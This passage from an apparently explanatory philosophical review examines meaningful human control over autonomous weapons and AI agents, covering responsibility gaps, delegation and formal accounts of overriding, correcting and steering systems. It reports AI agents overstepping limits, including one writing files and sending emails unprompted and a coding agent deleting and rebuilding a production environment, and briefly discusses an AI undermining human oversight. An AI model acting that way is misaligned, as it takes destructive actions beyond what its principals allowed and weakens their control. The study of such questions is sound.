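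A weapon can also pass both tests in a criminal attack. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but uses it anyway for the military advantage. The weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she understands what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that she is plainly guilty. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't prevent atrocities, though it makes it possible to blame someone for them.

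### Whose reasons count

The case of the criminal commander raises a difficulty for the tracking condition. If her reasons count because the weapon in fact serves them, the condition is easy to meet, since nearly every working machine serves somebody's reasons. If only the reasons that ought to guide an attack count, her weapon fails the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were wrong to say it passes.

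People in the chain may also disagree even when none of them is a criminal. Suppose the designers program a drone never to attack within 500 metres of a hospital. A commander finds a radar 300 metres from one and has good evidence that the building is empty. She orders an attack, but the drone does not carry it out because it responds to the designers' reasons and not to hers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the reasons don't have to be the operator's. They may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or others, and the norms that apply determine which are relevant. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules a society has adopted, and perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They accept that people who agree on the tracking condition but disagree about the norms can also disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

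This works fairly well for cars, since almost everyone agrees that traffic law should override the driver. It works less well for weapons, where people often disagree about which norms should apply. Two experts might agree on what a drone would do in every situation and still disagree about whether it was under control.

An enemy who hijacked the drone might meet both conditions too, since it would respond to his reasons and he might understand its capabilities and his own guilt. The account is right in the sense that he does control the drone, but this isn't what people want when they ask for human control over their country's weapons. The best repair is probably to specify whose control is meant. The drone that won't attack near a hospital is then under the designers' control in that respect, not the commander's, and a government can decide which of them should be in charge.

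Wood rejects the tracking condition for a different reason. He can set the thermostat in his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it will keep the room at that temperature. If a colleague who will fall ill in a cold room is coming, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. Wood argues that if he forgets to turn it up, he has neglected a duty but has not lost control of the thermostat. He also argues that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still has control of the rifle and is using it with criminal negligence.

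The thermostat shows that ordinary control doesn't depend on moral reasons, which is consistent with every earlier account. But it may not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because they apply their condition to the person and the device together, and Wood could have turned the dial. Wood anticipates this objection with a thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning, but that case should be compared with the commander, who likewise can act only before launch and has to think ahead.

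The rifle example conflates two things someone might control. The person firing controls whether the rifle goes off, but not where the bullets land. Wood concludes that we control tools but never fully control outcomes, yet people who live nearby care mainly about where the bullets land.

Wood's defence of autonomous weapons assumes that the weapon doesn't learn during a mission, and he says that machines that do are likely to be among those nobody should deploy. Matthias was worried about machines that learn, so Wood's examples don't refute premise 2 for such machines.

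### Whether the requirement amounts to a ban

Wood also complains that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". If a person must directly control each attack, no weapon that selects its own targets can comply, however carefully people use it. The same rule would forbid some missile defences that few people object to, because these defences have to react faster than a person can. It might even forbid a shell that scatters many small warheads, since the gunner can't know what each one will hit.

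Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, would accept part of this description. Wood quotes it as saying that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can effectively guarantee meaningful control, so it is open about wanting a ban. His complaint has more force against anyone who says a well-designed weapon could be under human control, but defines control in a way that no weapon could satisfy.

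Roff and Moyes can avoid the charge, depending on how large an "attack" is. They use the word in its legal sense, in which one attack can involve several uses of force against several targets. They rule out a weapon that goes on from one attack to another without a human order. A drone that searches one valley for one group of radars might comply, but it would not if it then flew to the next valley and began again. They admit that nobody has fixed how far an attack can extend in space or time, and they worry that armies will stretch the word as their weapons become more capable. By their reasoning, an attack has become too large when the commander can no longer predict what will happen in it.

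A human decision before each strike doesn't guarantee meaningful control. Wood gives the example of programs that analyse intelligence and recommend targets, with a person approving every strike. People tend to trust such recommendations, especially when they're based on more data than a person could read. Someone who always agrees is no longer using their own judgement. Wood thinks that person may have less meaningful control than soldiers who plan an attack carefully and then launch a weapon they can't call back.

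### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Tracking and tracing were meant to close responsibility gaps. Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks, who have worked on the question together since at least 2023, think that there are none to close. On their definition, a gap exists when a machine or an organisation has done something for which blame is fitting, although we can blame no human being for it. They argue that this is incoherent:

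1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.
4. So blame can't be fitting when there is nobody we can blame.

Premise 2 is open to dispute. A bankrupt man who can't repay his friend still seems to have a reason to repay her. Someone who accepts this can say that we may have a reason to blame somebody for a death even when there is nobody to blame. The argument also depends on its definition of a gap. Da Silva instead describes a mismatch between what our theories allow and what our intuitions demand, and it is coherent to have intuitions that no theory can satisfy.

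Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore also try to explain the intuitions away. Sometimes a terrible event is an accident and blame isn't fitting, and sometimes someone is to blame but people have looked in the wrong place. The engineers of a self-driving car may have been negligent months before it crashed, just as a saboteur is to blame for a crash that happens when he is miles away. This also answers the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, since anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

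Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also find a mistake in Sparrow's remark that if a human had done what the weapon did, we would charge that person with a war crime. They reply that a young child is a better comparison than an adult for a machine that can't understand moral reasons, and that when a young child causes a death, we don't conclude that some blame is missing.

The reply is persuasive about how much blame the machine deserves, but it is less helpful to the victims' families. They may accept that nobody was negligent and still feel that a death caused by an army's weapon is different from one caused by a child.

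### Control gaps

Something may be wrong with a machine even if nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a *control gap* when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. By moral control they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers can often get it to behave as if it had it.

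They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to more risk than they should have to accept. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes may cause as much harm without having a control gap. The drunk driver has the gap even if he gets home safely. This is an advantage over the idea of a responsibility gap, which appears only after a harm, because an inspector could find a control gap in a drone that has never flown a mission.

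The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to make sure it has no control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call these people *enablers*, to distinguish them from operators, and describe four ways to carry out the duty. Enablers can make the machine a moral agent, which nobody currently knows how to do. They can give people meaningful human control over it, so that an operator who understands the machine can correct what it does. They can engineer it to be safer, for instance by adding a device that shuts it down outside a set area. Or they can change where and how people may use it through rules and institutions, as when a regulator keeps drones away from towns.

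The first two methods increase control, while the other two reduce how much control the machine needs. A drone with a tiny warhead, confined to an empty desert, might have no control gap even if nobody could influence it. This suggests that a control gap is a kind of unacceptable risk, and that control is only one way to reduce it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might be content with that, since they want to turn attention from blame to danger. But it means that the absence of a control gap doesn't imply that someone is in control.

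It also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Some critics took them to imply that a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than people. They deny this and say that we may hold machines to a higher standard, because we forgive some human failings that we needn't forgive in something we built, but they don't say how much higher that standard should be.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. The two call for different remedies. If investigators can't tell whether a programmer or a commander caused a wrongful drone attack, better records might help. If the programmer knew the drone's limits but the commander decided where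 to send it, records would only document the problem. Fixing it would require changing who knows the drone's limits or who decides where to send it.

### Sharing responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks people look for a gap in responsibility because they look for one guilty person. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, describes a drone strike that needs several people. A soldier on the ground sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does something different toward a shared end, so Miller calls the killing a joint action. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The responsibility belongs to the individuals, not to a separate group mind.

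Miller extends this to autonomous weapons. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. None of them can use the unpredictability as an excuse, because they are responsible for accepting it. He would therefore reject the step from premise 2 to the conclusion that nobody is to blame.

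Miller doesn't think unpredictability always destroys control. A learning weapon might be acceptable if it stopped learning during missions, carried little explosive, flew only a short distance and operated where there were no civilians. But he distinguishes human control from what he calls machine control. A machine can select among options, act on data and correct its errors by feedback, and in that sense it can control a gun. A human controller also understands the moral significance of their actions and can respond to a moral reason because it is one. On his view, a machine can at best follow a substitute, such as a rule against shooting when unarmed people are close by, which limits how well any weapon could track human reasons without a person's help.

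Miller therefore wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override once they are active. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One reason is that an override usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

An override also doesn't always give its user much control. In the best case, the operator has enough time and information to judge each strike. When many aircraft attack at once, she may be able to stop the weapon's whole response but not to judge each shot, and Miller thinks this can be acceptable if no civilians are nearby. The hardest case is a single fast attacker close to civilians. The operator can physically press the key, but she has no time to make an informed decision. Miller treats this as an acute dilemma whose answer might depend on the setting. Her key then resembles the "fire" button that Roff and Moyes said was not enough, except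 that it stops the weapon.

Joint responsibility doesn't by itself resolve the case of the programmer and the commander, who each had half of what tracing requires. Miller proposes redesigning their jobs. An army could create a post whose holder must learn the weapon's limits, approve each use and answer for the results. Perhaps nobody had that duty before, but whoever accepts the post takes it on. The weapon may still kill the wrong person even if the holder does everything properly. The holder would not then deserve blame, but could owe the victim's family an explanation, and the army could owe them compensation.

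## Control as setting goals and delegating the rest

In the fifth account of control, being in control means setting goals and getting them achieved, whoever settles the details. The commander in Miller's drone strike decides that the strike should go ahead, and other people find the target and fire. Most of us would still say that she is in control of the operation, and this account treats her position as the normal one. If she started telling the operator how to hold the joystick, she would probably have less control over the result.

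### Setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of this account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They object that academics, companies and governments warn about "loss of control" over AI without first defining control, which leaves it unclear what would be lost. Most of these warnings concern people's failure to constrain what an AI does, but Chin and colleagues think people care at least as much about whether they can still get what they need.

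One definition of control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states.

The goal must be plausibly attainable, which rules out faster-than-light travel. Success must also be reliable, so a lottery winner isn't in control even though he gets what he wanted. Finally, the outcome must depend on what we do. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever we do, so wanting it to rise doesn't put us in control of it. The same condition excludes the spectator at the airfield fence. How reliable the success must be depends on the context, so the account is closer to Shepherd's dependable success than to Rescher's guarantee.

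The main difference from Dennett's definition is that Chin and colleagues relate a controller to a goal rather than to a system. Dennett's definition is about a pilot's control of a drone, while theirs treats the drone as a means of reaching the pilot's goal. (They call the means a "system", but nobody need be trying to control it.) Suppose a traveller boards a shuttle bus that goes only to the airport. She can't make it go to the museum, so by Dennett's definition she doesn't control the bus. She is still in control of getting to the airport, because she chose that goal and a reliable means of achieving it. If she had wanted to go to the museum, she would have taken a different bus.

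Chin and colleagues also distinguish being in control of one goal from being in control generally. Let f(g, m) be "yes" if g is a plausible goal and m is a means that can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of g if, among the means available to them,

∃m: f(g, m) = yes

A person is generally in control if they only ever set goals they can achieve and choose means that will achieve them. They can control a goal without controlling everything that contributes to it. A shepherd with a good dog can move the flock to the next field but can't decide where each sheep walks.

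The general definition seems too easy to meet. Suppose a prisoner sets himself only two goals, doing fifty press-ups a day and finishing a novel by Sunday. He achieves both every time, and neither is certain in advance, so he would count as being in control generally. Chin and colleagues say that someone in control can set goals freely, but that doesn't exclude the prisoner, who is free to want anything he likes. It would be better to borrow "might want" from the discussion of Dennett and ask how many goals he could achieve out of all those he might want.

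### What counts as losing control

On this account, control has four requirements. The controller must be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. The means of control must include a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Those means must also have enough of Ashby's variety to cope with disturbances, and that variety must be usable. A boiler powerful enough to heat a house in a blizzard won't do so if the owner has capped its output to save fuel. Anyone or anything that does part of the work must have goals that fit the controller's wherever the two overlap. A delivery company, for example, has no reason to mind if a driver wants to learn the guitar outside working hours.

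If any of these fails, some control is lost. A deadlocked parliament loses control because it can't set goals, and a driver dazzled by the sun loses it because they can't see. Suppose the delivery driver takes the truck across the border and sells the load. The truck works perfectly and he is fully in control of his own goals, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. We therefore have to ask who has lost control, and of which goal.

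Some goals serve others. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She could take another road, book a later flight or, if she hears of extreme weather at her destination, cancel the trip. In each case she gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one, such as having a holiday or staying safe. If she refuses to change her planned route, she may lose the whole holiday.

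They also apply this to the *Titanic*, saying that some survivors lost control of when they would arrive and with what luggage, but kept their higher goal of reaching America alive. This example is weaker than the tourist's, because getting a place in a lifeboat depended partly on luck, and by their own definition achieving a goal by luck isn't control.

On this view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts reliably, even though no AI is running the courts. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI. But Chin and colleagues grant that this would fail against an AI that could completely undermine human oversight. In that case, people would have to control the AI to achieve any other goal.

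The definition also makes losing control very common. Chin and colleagues count missing a train and losing an election as examples, so "losing control" no longer implies an emergency. They accept this and judge the importance of a loss by whether people can recover before it spreads to their higher goals. This test is sensible, but it means we learn little from a warning about loss of control unless it specifies the goals at risk.

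### The control paradox

People often use a machine to improve their control over a task, then worry that it is taking control away from them. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci named his book *The Control Paradox* (2020) after this pattern. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes his summary: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". His reason is that software controls many things better than we do. For example, we may have to let it drive if we want safer roads.

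This is less paradoxical once we specify what is being controlled. Suppose that human drivers crash on 10 of every 10,000 trips and self-driving cars on only one. A driver who lets the car drive gives up control over the steering, but on Shepherd's measure, her control over arriving without a crash rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. People can easily mistake giving up an activity for giving up its result.

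Di Nucci distinguishes controlling from having control, and delegating control from ceding or losing it. For example, when a chauffeur drives a woman's car, he does the controlling because he turns the wheel and presses the brake. She has control over where the car goes, even while she reads the newspaper. She delegates control as long as he drives on her behalf and she can give him new instructions or dismiss him. If she lends him the car for a month to use as he likes, she cedes control, because she gives up the power to direct it. If he steals the car, she loses control without her consent.

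These distinctions suggest that "delegate" is often a better word than "cede" for what the paradox requires. Someone who lets software steer but can still tell it where to go has not ceded control of the journey.

Delegation can turn into ceding without anybody deciding it should, because people can take back a task only if they are still able to do it. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Similarly, a passenger who hasn't driven for ten years may be unable to drive safely even with a steering wheel in front of her. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a person keeps nominal authority over a decision but loses any moral connection to its result.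 At worst, an organisation keeps such a person in the chain only to take the blame.

The claim that software does the job better also needs checking in each case. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. According to Chin and colleagues, service quality then fell sharply, especially in unusual cases, and the company resumed hiring people. Klarna had gained control over how fast it answered easy questions but lost some control over whether customers with difficult ones got help.

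Di Nucci extends the paradox to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, and many then feel they have no power at all. He suggests that this lack of direct control helps explain populism, and that a better understanding of delegation might be part of the answer.

In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argued that a lack of direct, conscious control over machines is not in principle a reason to fear them. They thought the difficult task was working out how much we can delegate to machines.

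### What a passenger must still be able to do

A passenger gets into a self-driving car and names the airport, and the car chooses one of three routes according to the traffic. She could have named any address on the map, so by Dennett's definition she controls where the car ends up but not how it gets there. On the goal-setting account, she is in control of her journey, and the route is a detail she has left to the car. If she wanted to see the coast on the way, the route would be part of her goal, and she would not control that part if the car ignored her wish.

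Halfway there, she might learn that her flight is cancelled, or the child beside her might fall ill. Her options then depend on which commands the car accepts during the ride.

| Commands the car accepts | If the flight is cancelled | If the child falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| None | She rides to the airport and then goes home | They reach a hospital late |
| Stop | She gets out and finds another way home | She gets out and urgently needs another car |
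| A new destination | The car takes her home | The car takes them to a hospital |

With the first car, she controls the destination only until she sets off, just as the rifleman controlled where his bullet went only until he fired. If her flight is cancelled on the way, she loses perhaps an hour, but if her child falls ill, the delay could be much more serious. This is why we want to be able to change our goals before a task is finished.

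The stop button gives her only negative control over the car. That may be enough to keep her in control of the journey in a city, where she can get out and travel another way, but it isn't enough on an empty mountain road. Being able to name a new destination can also let her stop, provided that the car accepts "the next safe place to pull over" as a destination.

These commands also have to take effect in time. If the car checks for new instructions every ten minutes while travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, it could go another 15 kilometres before responding. Chin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a guard passes a door every three minutes and a burglar has most of that time to break in.

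She also needs some information to know when to use the commands. Van de Poel and Sand quote Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. A person has to be satisfied that a process is under way that will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. Goodin was describing responsibility for a future result, but his conditions suit delegated control well because none of them requires the passenger to steer. If she wants to sleep, she could have the car wake her whenever it leaves the expected road. She would then be delegating some of the checking as well, and would need a reason to trust the alarm.

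A passenger may also set a goal that someone else suggested to her. Suppose the car recommends a restaurant that pays the manufacturer for customers, and she agrees to go. She has set a goal and the car achieves it. Chin and colleagues would say she has lost control if the new goal works against her higher ones, such as saving money. If the restaurant is the sort of place she likes, the suggestion has not reduced her control, whatever the manufacturer's motives.

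### Reaching the goal by unacceptable means

Suppose the passenger tells the car to get her to the airport by noon. It drives onto the pavement to avoid a queue, pedestrians jump out of the way, and it arrives at 11:55. If the car can do this every time, she has set an attainable goal and has a reliable means of achieving it. Yet she would never have agreed to drive along the pavement, and it seems wrong to say she was in control of what happened. This is the most serious objection to the goal-setting account.

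*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that people using an AI agent were surprised when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. The study compares this to the confusion of aircrew when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. Chin and colleagues describe a more damaging case from December 2025, when a coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an entire software environment at Amazon's cloud-computing business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Rebuilding software from scratch can be an effective way to repair it, but few customers would have accepted that approach.

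The passenger wanted to be at the airport by noon, and she was, so the problem is not a badly measured goal. Chin and colleagues imagine a case of bad measurement, in which a company pays its drivers a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, and a driver scans the parcels and keeps them. The company did not get what it wanted, and a better measure of delivery would help.

The natural reply is that limits on the means were part of her goal all along. Let G be the set of outcomes in which she reaches the airport by noon, and L the set in which nobody is endangered and the car breaks no law. She wanted an outcome that belongs to both:

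G ∩ L

The car achieved G but not L, so she was not in control of her actual goal.

This reply works only if her goal covers how the result comes about as well as the state of the world at the end of the task. If the pedestrians all got out of the way unhurt, the world at noon might look much as it would have after a safe drive. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish between a result and how it comes about, which van de Poel and Sand explain with the killing of a mayor. "The mayor was killed" describes a result that an assassin or lightning could bring about, whereas "the mayor was killed by me" includes how it happened. A goal that limits the means is like the second description.

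But people can exclude only the means they foresee. The passenger may have thought to forbid speeding, but probably not driving on pavements. She wouldn't need to tell a human chauffeur this, because people rely on much shared knowledge that nobody states.

Shared knowledge prevents mistakes in delegated work only if someone who has it checks the result. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took it as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement, and the chief executive lost his job. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's internal investigation, someone had asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan for the tumbler. The tool supplied a catchy one, as requested, and it went into the promotion. Seven people reportedly took part in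 approving the promotion, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later and never sent to them.

The passenger could forbid anything she would object to. This rule covers every case, but the car has to work out what she would object to, which brings the account close to the tracking condition. Or she could allow only means she has approved in advance, such as ten particular roads. The car would then never surprise her, but a flood that closed those roads would leave her stranded. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and variety, since rules that keep a delegate in line with our goals also reduce what it can do when something goes wrong. Limits on the means can therefore make success less reliable, and reliability is one of the two things the definition requires.

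Another option is for the machine to ask. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that a system carry out tasks of low importance or low uncertainty without interruption, and require a person to step in when it is less certain. This helps when the machine can recognize that a step is questionable, but a car that doesn't detect a problem with driving on the pavement won't ask about it. If it asks too often, the passenger may start agreeing without thinking. She could instead watch the road and press the stop button when the car heads for the pavement. Then she wouldn't have to foresee anything, but she would have to pay attention throughout the ride, and she may have taken the car so that she could work or sleep.

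In practice, passengers mostly rely on other people's foresight. Designers program the car to follow traffic rules, which legislators have revised over more than a century of accidents. The car pursues the passenger's goal within limits she has never read, so she shares control of the journey with the people who set them. A commander who orders a drone to destroy the radars in a valley depends in the same way on the people who decided what it must not hit, and they have much less experience to draw on than traffic legislators do.

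## Whether control ends when the system selects its own state

The passenger's car chose one of three routes, and the hunting drone chooses which radar to attack. On the goal-setting account, people can leave such choices to a machine and still be in control, but Dennett's definition seems to imply that they can't. Suppose the drone finds several radars in its search area and dives on one of them.

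1. The operator can start the drone, but she can't make it attack target 2 rather than target 3.
2. Attacking target 2 and attacking target 3 both belong to the drone's normal range.
3. To control a system, one must be able to drive it into whichever of its normal states one might want.
4. So the operator doesn't control the drone.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the drone being a weapon, so it might seem to apply to anything that selects its own states, such as a dog or a chauffeur. If it did, Taddeo and Blanchard would be wrong to think that a fully autonomous machine can still be under human control.

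The argument is valid, and its third premise is just Dennett's definition. Its first premise is true of the pilot who marked out a search area and pressed a key. But the general conclusion follows only if that premise is true of every operator of a self-controlling system, and whether it is depends on what else the operator can do.

### Overriding, correcting and predicting

An operator who says "I can make it attack target 2" might mean that her input determines the target, whatever the system chooses. She might instead mean that she can see what it has chosen and correct it. Or she might mean that she can predict what it will choose in response to each input, and so can pick one that leads it to target 2.

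Let u be the operator's input, v the system's choice and r(u, v) the state that results. She can *override* the system to produce state s if

∃u ∀v: r(u, v) = s

She can *correct* it if

∀v ∃u: r(u, v) = s

and she learns v in time to pick the right u. To override, she needs one input that works against every choice the system could make. To correct, she may use a different input for each choice. She can *steer by prediction* if the system follows some rule g, so that v = g(u), and she knows an input for which

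r(u, g(u)) = s

These abilities require different powers. A joystick that always beats the software lets the pilot override it, and she doesn't even need to know what the software had picked. To correct a choice, she has to see it and have both the time and the means to change it. (A veto lets her cancel a choice but not replace it.)

A pilot can steer a drone by prediction even without a radio link. If the drone attacks the first radar it detects, and she knows where the radars are, she can send it in from the east so that it detects target 2 first. She can't see or redirect it after launch, but she has made it attack target 2, and she would have sent it in from the north if she had wanted it to attack target 3.

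Her predictions help her control the drone only because different inputs lead it to make different choices. If it would attack target 3 whichever direction it approached from, she could predict its behaviour perfectly and still have no control over it, like an astronomer who predicts an eclipse.

An operator can control a system that selects its own state by predicting its choice and steering accordingly, or by correcting the choice afterwards, but not by overriding it. If the joystick fixes the state whatever the software chooses, the software isn't selecting that state. The general conclusion that control ends when a system selects its own state is therefore false. By Dennett's own definition, the pilot who chooses the direction of approach controls which radar the drone attacks, even though the drone selects it. The argument still works against a pilot who doesn't know where the radars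 are and has no link to the drone, because she can't override, correct or predict its choice.

### How much room the system has

Whether an operator can correct a system's choices depends partly on how large those choices are. Suppose she wants to keep a quantity x at 0, such as the drone's distance in kilometres from a line down the middle of a valley. In each round, she sees x and moves it by u, which can be up to 1 in either direction. Then the system moves it by v, which can be up to c in either direction:

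next x = x + u + v, where −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and −c ≤ v ≤ c

Let x start at 0 and c be 0.5. Whatever the system does, x ends the first round between −0.5 and 0.5. The operator can bring it back to 0 before the system chooses again, so x never ends a round more than 0.5 from where she wants it.

If c is 1.5, the worst choices take x further away every time, even though she pushes back as hard as she can:

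| Round | x at the start | Operator's u | System's v | x at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The system becomes unmanageable when c exceeds 1, because it can then move x further in a round than the operator can move it back. The system selects its own moves whether c is above or below 1, so self-selection can't be the cause.

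Her strength helps only if she gets information at the right time. With c at 0.5, she can't make x end each round at exactly 0, because the system moves last. If she saw v before choosing u, she could cancel it completely. If she saw x one round late, she could only keep it within 1 of 0, because two of the system's moves would always be unanswered. If she never saw x, the system could move it another 0.5 away from 0 every round, even though she is twice as strong.

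The system's goal also matters. Suppose c is 1.5 and the system tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to add or subtract 1.5. x will sometimes wander, but the operator will keep pulling it back. It reaches a distance of 3 within four rounds only if all four tosses come out the same, a one-in-eight chance. A system that opposed her would always reach that distance within four rounds.

If the system aimed at 0, it would bring x there in every round, and the operator would welcome its strength, but she still wouldn't control x. If she changed her mind and wanted x at 2, she could push it up by 1, but the system would bring it straight back to 0. Like the spectator at the airfield fence, she had what she wanted only because it was going to happen anyway. To control such a strong system, she needs its aim to change when hers does.

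If two controllers' aims stay opposed, the result depends on their limits. *Social Control* (Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, 1992) models two controllers with different targets for the same quantity, each pushing in proportion to how far the quantity is from its target. If they are equally strong, they push against each other until both reach their maximum. If one is stronger, it dominates, but it reaches its target exactly only if it can cancel everything the other does. Even then, it has to do more work than it would unopposed. In an example from tsvibt (2022), a pseudonymous writer on how minds control things, someone sets the heating to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work harder.

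### Control over coarse states

A pilot who can't choose between target 2 and target 3 might reply that she controls the drone's coarse states. She can keep it on the ground, have it attack a radar in this area or, if the abort key works, send it home. There is a good argument for this reply.

Winning quotes the brain scientist Donald MacKay, who discussed in 1962 what it means to say that a two-way switch has two possible states. An actual switch is an array of molecules, and its history allows only one arrangement of them. It has two possible states only because we describe it in general terms that leave most of this out. Winning also quotes the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who held that a system under control must have alternative behaviours, and that some rule must connect the input with one or another of them. If both are right, every claim to control something is about coarse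 states, which leave out such detail. Someone who turns on a light doesn't choose the arrangement of the molecules in the switch. So the fact that a drone settles a detail its operator left open can't by itself show that she has no control over the drone.

MacKay's point also affects the second premise of the argument from self-selection. The drone can attack either target 2 or target 3 only if we ignore the direction of its approach, the weather and the state of its software. Once we include enough of these details, only one target is possible. An operator can therefore sometimes gain control just by learning more about a machine, because she can then bring about a response that used to look like an open choice.

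The defence fails when differences within the coarse state matter to somebody. No one cares which molecules move in a light switch. But if target 2 stands in open desert and target 3 is on the roof of a clinic, the difference matters a great deal to the people in the clinic. The pilot may truthfully say that she controls whether the drone attacks "a radar in this area", but those people need somebody to control which radar it attacks.

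Coarse states that one can bring about are also too easy to find. The owner of a drone can always ensure that it is "somewhere on Earth". Pattee's condition explains why this isn't an achievement, since none of the owner's inputs leads to a different state.

In *Control*, Kearns uses a tightrope walker to distinguish three ways control can be greater or smaller. The walker's control is *effective* because he reliably does what he intends, *fine* because his movements are precise, and *extensive* because he controls many things about his body and the rope. The pilot's control over the hunting drone may be very effective but not fine enough to spare the clinic.

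### Steering a system by its own responses

The pilot who chose the direction of approach was using a method that Dennett describes on page 56 of *Elbow Room*. As Wheeler reports it, one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing without taking away its self-control, by controlling the outside factors that cause its own mechanisms to make it act in predictable ways.

Mindreadings' *Behavioral Control* lets people try to control a simulated sheep that has a goal of its own. It is based on perceptual control theory, which holds that living things act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive. The user moves a sheepdog left and right with the mouse, and has about 40 seconds to keep a stray sheep near its herd. The sheep tries to keep a shoot of grass between itself and the dog, regardless of where the herd is, so when the dog moves out of line, the sheep moves to compensate.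 Where the sheep wants the dog to appear behind the grass also changes during the run, so the user has to watch and correct as well as predict.

The program then measures how far, on average, the sheep strayed from the herd and how far its view departed from the one it wanted. With some practice, the user can keep the sheep where she wants it, and the sheep keeps its view about as well as when the dog stands still. The sheep selects all its movements and gets what it wants, while the user controls where it goes. Somebody programmed the sheep to respond this way, so the demonstration shows only that this combination is possible, and real sheep may be harder to control.

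*Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (Winning, 2021) again draws on MacKay, this time for the idea that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. A sheepdog, for example, herds sheep without touching them. Suppose the strong system in the numerical example, with c = 1.5, always moves as far as it can towards a lamp, and the operator decides where to put the lamp. If she puts it at 4, x goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 3, then to 4, and stays there without any push from her. The strength that made the system unmanageable now helps her, because the system uses it to move towards wherever she puts the lamp.

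This method depends on the system not strongly objecting to where the operator steers it. The simulated sheep cares only about its view, which it can have anywhere along the field. If it badly wanted to reach the far hedge, it might put up with the sight of the dog, and the user would have to block its way. Mindreadings warns that trying to control another controller without regard to its goals is likely to cause conflict, and recommends getting its cooperation instead.

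The operator also has to know how the system will respond. Winning distinguishes *closed-ended* control, in which a fixed relation connects each input to a response, from *open-ended* control, in which a controller selects whatever is appropriate because it is appropriate. His example is fumarase, an enzyme involved in respiration, which reacts with fumaric acid. A hypothetical open-ended fumarase would do whatever best helped respiration, even if that meant reacting with a different molecule. Winning uses the distinction to ask which explanations in biology count as mechanical, but it also matters to anyone who hopes to control a system that chooses its own states.

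A drone that always attacks the first radar it detects is closed-ended, so the operator needs only a list of its responses. To steer an open-ended system, she has to work out what it would consider appropriate, which can be easier than listing its responses. For example, she can get a strong chess player to capture a rook by making the capture the best move on the board, without knowing how the player's brain works. But a player who is better at chess than she is may see a better move that she missed, and then her prediction fails.

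She may also be wrong about what the system responds to. Wheeler describes a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a network trained to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. The researchers changed the pixels of some car pictures so slightly that people couldn't see any difference, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Designers can add altered pictures to the training set, though Wheeler suspects that the problem would then reappear elsewhere.

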